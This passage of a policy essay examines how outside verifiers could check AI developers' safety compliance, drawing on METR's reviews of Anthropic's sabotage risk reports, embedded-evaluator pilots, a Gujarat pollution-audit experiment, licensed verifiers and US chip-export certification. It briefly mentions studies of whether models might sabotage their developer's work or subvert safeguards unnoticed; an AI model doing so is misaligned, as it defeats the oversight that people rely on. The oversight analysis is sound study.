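Interviews can fail if staff withhold information. Homewood and colleagues note that staff may fear retaliation or be bound by confidentiality agreements. They also cite research in which groups acted dishonestly when their members shared a reward. The release of 100 million dollars is a shared reward, since it might pay the salary of everyone the verifier interviews. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and whistleblower protection should help, and the developer could confirm in writing that its confidentiality agreements do not cover the review.

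Developers can publish nothing about a review, acknowledge that it took place, or release a summary or a detailed report, and they can disclose more to some readers than to others. In a release arrangement, the investor would want at least a summary with the reasons for any failure. The most thorough review that Homewood and colleagues describe is done annually by a Big Four firm and specialists, uses all four tiers of evidence, and includes a public summary. After a serious failure, the developer would delay certain actions until it complied. Homewood and colleagues let the developer decide whether to delay, whereas the hypothetical deal would let outsiders enforce the delay.

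### A review that METR completed

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had both committed to compliance reviews, but no completed one appears to be public. The closest examples are reviews of risk reports. In the report, a developer argues that its models pose little danger, and an outside reviewer then judges that argument.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has completed several reviews for Anthropic. The first, from October 2025, covered a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) read the unredacted draft, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance. The report and the review both went through several revisions. A later edition of the report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*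 (2026) found that it generally presented its evidence clearly.

METR's (2026) review, published on 8 May, was more critical. It covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR had access to non-public material, some of it from an earlier review.

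Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could automate it completely.

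METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so since its release.

On the basis of this review, Anthropic would have met a release condition requiring the reviewer to agree that the risk was very low, but failed a similar one requiring the developer's evidence to support that claim. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR accumulated only after the model's release, so a verifier working before then would not have had it. METR was also judging an argument and did not check whether Anthropic had followed its policy.

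METR (2026) ran a broader exercise in early 2026 covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tested internal models, examined non-public evidence on how the companies control their AI agents, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but had no editorial control over that report. An investor relying on such an exercise would want the private report, since the public one might omit important evidence.

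Reviews of this kind are not yet automatic. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power to request them. It had not requested one for the August 2026 Risk Report, according to Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Whether a framework can produce a pass or a fail

Many frameworks are too loosely worded for a reviewer to say whether the developer complied. Homewood and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first framework called its risk thresholds "speculative". Anthropic's 2025 policy stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input", so the company complied whether or not it consulted anyone. The July 2026 version calls for frontier developers to make "a strong argument" that their models are safe, but notes that people may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. It also describes the goals in Anthropic's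 safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. A reviewer may therefore have to report that it can't determine compliance, which leaves the escrow agent with no instruction to follow.

The parties can avoid much of this problem by turning the framework into specific acts. Homewood and colleagues do this for the goal of keeping a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after release. They break the goal into controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no", such as whether two named staff monitor the safety case and whether the team reviews the threats every quarter. The invented examples below apply the same method to the hypothetical deal.

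| Loose wording | Wording a verifier can check |
|---|---|
| Seek outside advice where appropriate | Get written comments from two named experts at least ten working days before release |
| Test models regularly | Run the listed tests on the final file before release and every six months afterwards |
| Limit access to the weights | Require two people to approve every copy, and log each approval |
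| Apply adequate safeguards | Delay release if the named testers bypass the filters within 40 hours of work |

Precise contract terms can penalise harmless lapses. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it later extended the interval to six months. The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Such omissions can make a dangerous model look safe, although Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. A contract that specified only the deadline would have penalised the delay without addressing the missing techniques. A better contract would list the required techniques and allow a short period to make up missed deadlines.

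Outsiders need no special access to check whether a developer has published a document it promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, as reported by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. A requirement to publish is easy to verify, though the parties may still disagree about whether something already published counts. Confirming that an assessment was published does not establish that it is any good.

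The deal has to name a dated version of the developer's framework, because developers change their frameworks. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered a review by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In a contract lasting several years, however, a dated version could bind the developer to tests that have become useless. The parties could let the developer substitute a newer version once the verifier certifies that no condition in the contract has become easier to meet.

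## Who pays, appoints and corrects the verifier

A verifier with full access to a developer can still report what its client wants to hear. If the developer in the hypothetical deal chooses and pays the verifier, a strict verifier risks losing next year's work. If the investor chooses and pays, the verifier may lean towards raising false alarms. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from polluting factories in India.

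### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in Gujarat, India, have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures water and air pollution, and files a report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different terms for auditors would make the reports more accurate.

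The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

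The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool. The fee in the first year was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
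4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of plant, so they never competed for work with the auditors they checked.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. For suspended particles in chimney gases, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as only just within it (between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit). The colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded the limit and only 19 per cent were just within it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings were false passes.

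The new terms cut false passes by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported a pass rate about 18 percentage points lower at the plants with the new terms. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme.

These results give a rough idea of p, the verifier's detection rate in the hypothetical deal. The table uses q = 0, on the assumption that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

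| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit when the colleges measured | 44% | 38% |
| Readings that auditors falsely passed | 29% | 5% |
| Implied detection rate p | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Largest gain from a violation that 100 million dollars would deter | $35 million | $86 million |

If the same rates applied to AI, changing the verifier's terms would help the investor as much as more than doubling the money in escrow.

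### What happened to the pollution

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with the new terms than at plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how far readings typically are from their average.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

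The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The plants that reduced their pollution were mainly the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities over 70 per cent of the time. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. An honest AI verifier would likewise have little influence on a developer that expects the investor to overlook a modest violation.

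### Why the four changes can't be separated

Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required many more plants. The changes also depend on one another. A higher fee without rechecks might just give the auditor more money to keep or share with the plant. With rechecks but no random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

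The evidence on individual parts is only suggestive. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported at plants in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This compares years rather than randomly chosen groups, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the increase. There is also tentative evidence that after the colleges rechecked one of an auditor's clients, that auditor became more accurate at plants under the old terms.

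Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits in January 2015. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, says the reform included random assignment of auditors and rechecks of their work, but does not mention central payment or pay for accuracy. A partial version might work less well than the experiment did. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results could fade over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

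### From hundreds of plants to a few developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, but an investor looking for an organisation that can examine a leading AI developer may find three or four, each with different skills. A random draw from such a short list leaves a developer with little uncertainty about who will examine it. Frequent changes would also be wasteful, because each new evaluator needs time to learn how the company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this initial work is substantial.

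Occasional rechecks also deter less when an auditor does few audits. If each audit has a 20 per cent chance of a recheck, an auditor with 15 clients has a 96 per cent chance of facing at least one, but an AI evaluator with two clients has only a 36 per cent chance. Repeating part of every AI audit would be better than repeating one whole audit in five.

Accuracy pay is even harder to transfer. When two engineers measure the same chimney by the same method, a large gap between their results suggests that one is wrong, but competent reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a developer followed a loosely worded safety framework. Accuracy pay would suit checks with a definite answer, such as whether the model on the serving machines has the approved fingerprint.

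Auditors in a small market may have a stronger reason to protect their reputations, because everyone notices when a well-known auditor gets something badly wrong. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets may have this effect, but they don't think American experience supports relying on reputation alone.

### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank denied the top AAA grade by one agency could go to a more compliant one. The government certified the agencies, but a strict one would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for leniency was years away.

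Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. In one, a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex loan securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

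The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. Andersen's clients deserted it after Enron collapsed in 2001, but Enron's shareholders and lenders had already lost their money. Andersen's downfall also left fewer large accounting firms, and Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying another. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. Regulators of AI evaluators could face the same problem, because striking off one organisation might remove a quarter of the qualified reviewers.

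Reforms after these failures mostly left the client in charge of hiring. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of US public companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to those clients. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had asked Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The import inspectors that governments hired come close to an exception.

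### Who funds the AI evaluators

The organisations that evaluate leading AI models are small, and most are nonprofits. METR is one of the better funded, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them.

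An evaluator that refuses a fee avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but still depends on the developer for access. A developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time, much as a Gujarat plant could hire a different auditor. METR nevertheless published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, and Anthropic later gave METR more access.

Donations may not be enough if demand for evaluations grows. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in a CNBC report that the field needs a viable business model (reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

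Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of one of its evaluators, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, should have no other significant business with it.

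Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's money, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy because the two are business partners. An investor could reasonably accept Accenture's tests as evidence and still want another organisation to sign the certificate.

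Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will have OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it charges nothing for the evaluation.

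### What Anthropic agreed

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to match him, but negotiations over the details were difficult. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

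On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR can say publicly, without revealing what was removed, whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Readers will then at least know when a missing passage might matter.

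So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that Anthropic compares METR's access to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or end their access, whereas Anthropic chose METR and made the arrangement voluntarily.

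### The OpenAI dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. It is unclear from the public accounts who is right.

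The dispute could affect verification either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. If staff can't tell which conversations might get them fired, verifiers will get less evidence from interviews. A release contract could name the verifier's staff and state that employees may answer their questions.

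### What OpenAI agreed

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlined the terms for its four outside assessors. The table compares two of these arrangements with two at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model design | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can criticise |
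| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, interviews with staff OpenAI has selected | Two reports, with redactions whose effects Apollo can explain |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, selected tests and a handful of models | Results for released models only, with redactions |

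Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's restrictions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear disputes.

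METR's assessment covers misbehaviour in one large training run, a scope that OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal.

Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, reposted by HeadTopics). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). OpenAI replies that no standards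 for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can only say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. In a voluntary pilot, OpenAI risks little more than some embarrassment by declining. But under the hypothetical release contract, a developer that declined to confirm a fact the verifier needed would get no certificate and no payment.

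The pilots would also be of limited use to an investor in that deal. As thezvi points out, none of the four assesses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so none could support a certificate for the fourth condition.

### The White House accord

OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the leading US developers signed on 29 September 2026. The developers agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess those controls. An independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the response.

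Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both comply even if their assessments differed greatly in quality. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap she describes is real. An investor that made payment conditional on "an assessment under the accord" would be accepting whatever assessor the developer chose.

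### Licensed verification organisations

Some reformers want governments to decide who can act as a verifier. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out one such plan in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar one. As Scholl summarises the idea:

1. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes.
2. It licenses private independent verification organisations, which decide how to check that developers meet those standards.
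3. A developer can choose to join, and if one of these organisations certifies it, the developer gains partial protection from lawsuits.
4. An organisation that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence.

This is a release arrangement because the government grants legal protection once a private verifier issues a certificate. Supporters expect verifiers to compete by inventing better and cheaper tests. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also argues that the scheme would insulate the facts about AI safety from political decisions.

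Scholl objects that verifiers would compete on speed and cost instead, and would require only the government's minimum. A developer has little reason to pay for a stricter verifier when all of them provide the same legal protection. Some customers might not mind a lenient verifier, because other people would bear much of the harm from an accident. He adds that Fathom's verifiers, unlike the private regulators in the Hadfield–Clark plan, could not impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Their main sanction would be to drop a paying client.

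Suppose a verifier earns 200,000 dollars a year in profit from a developer and expects leniency to keep the client for five more years. Leniency is then worth 1 million dollars, so a fine like the one FTX's accountants paid would not deter the verifier even if detection were certain. If the government catches only one lenient audit in five, the fine has to exceed 5 million dollars to deter it. Losing its licence could easily cost the verifier more than that, but the threat works only if the government is willing to revoke the licence.

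Supporters reasonably reply that if the government sets a high standard and checks the results, meeting the minimum is what it wants, and competition to do so cheaply is useful. This works best for harms that occur often enough to measure, such as financial losses from faulty AI agents. For a catastrophe that might happen once or never, a government could go years without learning that a verifier was too lenient.

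Scholl also considers assigning verifiers at random, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. He argues that this would destroy the competition that is meant to produce better tests. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors could not compete for particular plants, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. This suggests that a licensing body could assign verifiers at random and still reward accuracy, by giving more work to those whose findings are most often confirmed on recheck.

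In California, an early 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. The 2025 text of another bill, AB 1405, would have required certain AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment makes it easier to find and discipline an auditor, but Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they too needed certificates.

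### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy addresses a different weakness, and most need support from at least one other.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | A client withholding payment after a bad report | The client may still choose the verifier |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient verifier | The verifier may do careless work or take a bribe |
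| Rechecks | Errors and false reports that a second examiner can detect | Both examiners may rely on the same incomplete records |
| Pay for accuracy | Skimping on the work | Many judgements have no agreed right answer |
| Liability | Negligence that someone later discovers | The penalty may be too small or too late |
| Right to publish | Suppression of unfavourable findings | The verifier can't publish what it never saw |

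Under a release contract, the verifier should owe a legal duty to both sides, to avoid the construction certifier's bias towards caution. Small nonprofits might then need insurance or a cap on damages before they agreed to take part.

Rechecks are probably the most useful addition for a single deal, because they work even when only one organisation is qualified to do the full audit. The second examiner needs only enough skill to repeat part of the work, such as checking 20 randomly chosen log entries or rerunning one of the named evaluations. It should get some of its evidence from a different source.

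The investor and developer could combine several of these remedies. They would deposit the verifier's fee with the escrow agent alongside the 100 million dollars, and the agent would pay the fee regardless of what the verifier found. They would agree on a short list of organisations that had disclosed their commercial ties, and the agent would choose one at random. A second organisation would recheck part of the work before each payment. The verifier could also publish a list of what it asked to see and what the developer refused to show, even if the evidence itself stayed confidential.

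## Releasing compute: chip exports and cloud access

Since January 2026, companies exporting certain AI chips from the United States to China have needed a certificate from an independent laboratory before each shipment. This is the clearest working case of a third-party check before compute is released. But the laboratory examines only the chips, and no independent body checks what the buyer does with them.

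### The January 2026 chip rule

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and until this year officials presumed that they would refuse an application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips like Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Its rule took effect on 15 January and covers exports to China and Macau of chips below two limits:

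- **Total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000.** TPP is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on.
- **Memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.** This is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory.

An H200 has a TPP of about 16,000. This corresponds to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the same peak rate as the chips in the earlier compute accounting example.

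A sale under the rule works as follows:

1. The exporter applies for a licence, states the chip's specifications and certifies a list of facts about supply and the buyer.
2. BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant it. An exporter that meets every condition gets an individual review but has no right to a licence.
3. Before each shipment, the laboratory picks a representative sample of the batch and measures its performance.
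4. The laboratory certifies the result to the exporter, which sends the certificate to BIS and can then ship.

Only exports from the United States qualify. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that they would presumably incur a 25 per cent import duty.

### What the laboratory checks

The laboratory confirms that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, amount of packaged memory, and connection speed to other chips are no higher than the application states. This could catch an exporter trying to pass off a more powerful chip as an H200.

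To qualify, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory can't own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its fee.

These criteria exclude a laboratory that Nvidia owns, but the exporter still chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it, just as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they name a replacement. The rule does not require a second laboratory to repeat the tests, though BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the exporter's certifications, using any method it chooses. Rechecks would be simple, since two competent laboratories should get nearly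 the same figure for the same chip.

The rule sets no sample size. Even if 300 tested chips all pass, 1 per cent of a large batch could plausibly exceed the stated performance, by the sampling arithmetic given earlier. In an order of 75,000 chips, that would be 750 chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) also describes the test more broadly than the rule does, stating that the testing verifies "performance and security". The rule requires the laboratory to confirm only technical capabilities and functions, so a certificate is not evidence that a chip is free of hidden weaknesses.

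### What the exporter puts on paper

Apart from chip performance, BIS relies at first on documents that the exporter supplies.

| Subject | Evidence before shipment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Measurements of a sample | Independent laboratory |
| Supply for US customers | Sales and production data | Exporter |
| Exports capped at half of US shipments, by total processing performance | Shipment records | Exporter |
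| No military or weapons use | A confirmation | Exporter |
| Customer screening | A description of the procedures | Buyer, through the exporter |
| Remote users in China, Russia and six other places | A list | Buyer, through the exporter |
| No unauthorised transfer of weights trained on the chips, if the buyer rents them out | A promise | Buyer, through the exporter |
| Physical security | A description | Exporter |

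The promise about trained weights is probably the hardest to enforce, because BIS would learn of a transfer only from an informant or from the copy turning up elsewhere. Military use is also hard to rule out when a civilian company can run the work for someone else.

None of the conditions requires the buyer to evaluate its models, protect them from theft or follow a safety framework. The rule therefore covers little of what the investor in the hypothetical deal wants to know. An investor can still copy its procedure, in which a named outsider signs a certificate before each delivery.

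### How many chips have shipped

In February 2026 Nvidia had a licence to export a small number of H200 chips but had earned nothing from it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the United States had reportedly approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had yet to deliver any, because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

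Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that Hopper includes other chips besides the H200. If all the products had been H200s sold at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an AI chip, Nvidia would have sold about 80,000 chips.

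Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China (both reported in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of them as sales.

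Neither an official count of the exported chips nor any laboratory results appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a shipment has ever failed the test.

Even 10,000 chips per company, the figure that sounds confirmed, is a lot of compute. The developer's whole cluster in the earlier example is that size, and in 90 days it could do about three times the work that the hypothetical deal allows for one training run. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. If the chips stored in Hong Kong went through the January procedure, the United States has already released them.

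### Approvals for Gulf companies

The United States has also set conditions on the buyer's conduct for chip sales to the Gulf, but the government checks compliance itself. In November 2025 it approved sales to G42, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, in Saudi Arabia. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are more advanced than the H200. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but an outsider can't tell from that wording what would count as a breach. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS was discussing the requirements with the two companies and would monitor compliance.

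In July 2026 BIS moved to approving organisations in the UAE by name. Most shipments of AI chips there still need a licence, but UAE government agencies and eight US companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, are exempt. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 got the same exemption for 270 days. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), they must then either become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval, which depends partly on their compliance record.

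The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). The deadline works somewhat like a final tranche, because both companies could lose future chip supplies. But BIS has no leverage over chips already delivered unless it can threaten something else.

### Checking where the chips are

Approving a buyer means little if the buyer can resell the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of the buyer's premises, company attestations, and location signals from the chip.

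The location signal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. If that server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted the key. A chip that replies late should be checked further, since the network may have caused the delay.

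The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

Inspections might be less reliable, depending on how the Commerce Department schedules them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits. A buyer that knows the date can move chips back before the visit. The department could fix this by choosing random dates, which the wording doesn't rule out. Rehman is not a lawyer and was reading the version that a House committee passed in March.

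By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Nvidia had meanwhile announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

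### The cloud provider as gatekeeper

Location checks don't reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the checks will correctly show that every chip is in Malaysia. The cloud provider is in a better position to notice, since it signs the contract and meters the use, and it can also cut off access.

Until recently, US export law left most cloud access to advanced chips unregulated. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS changed its approach in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips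 to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide computing power with a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries.

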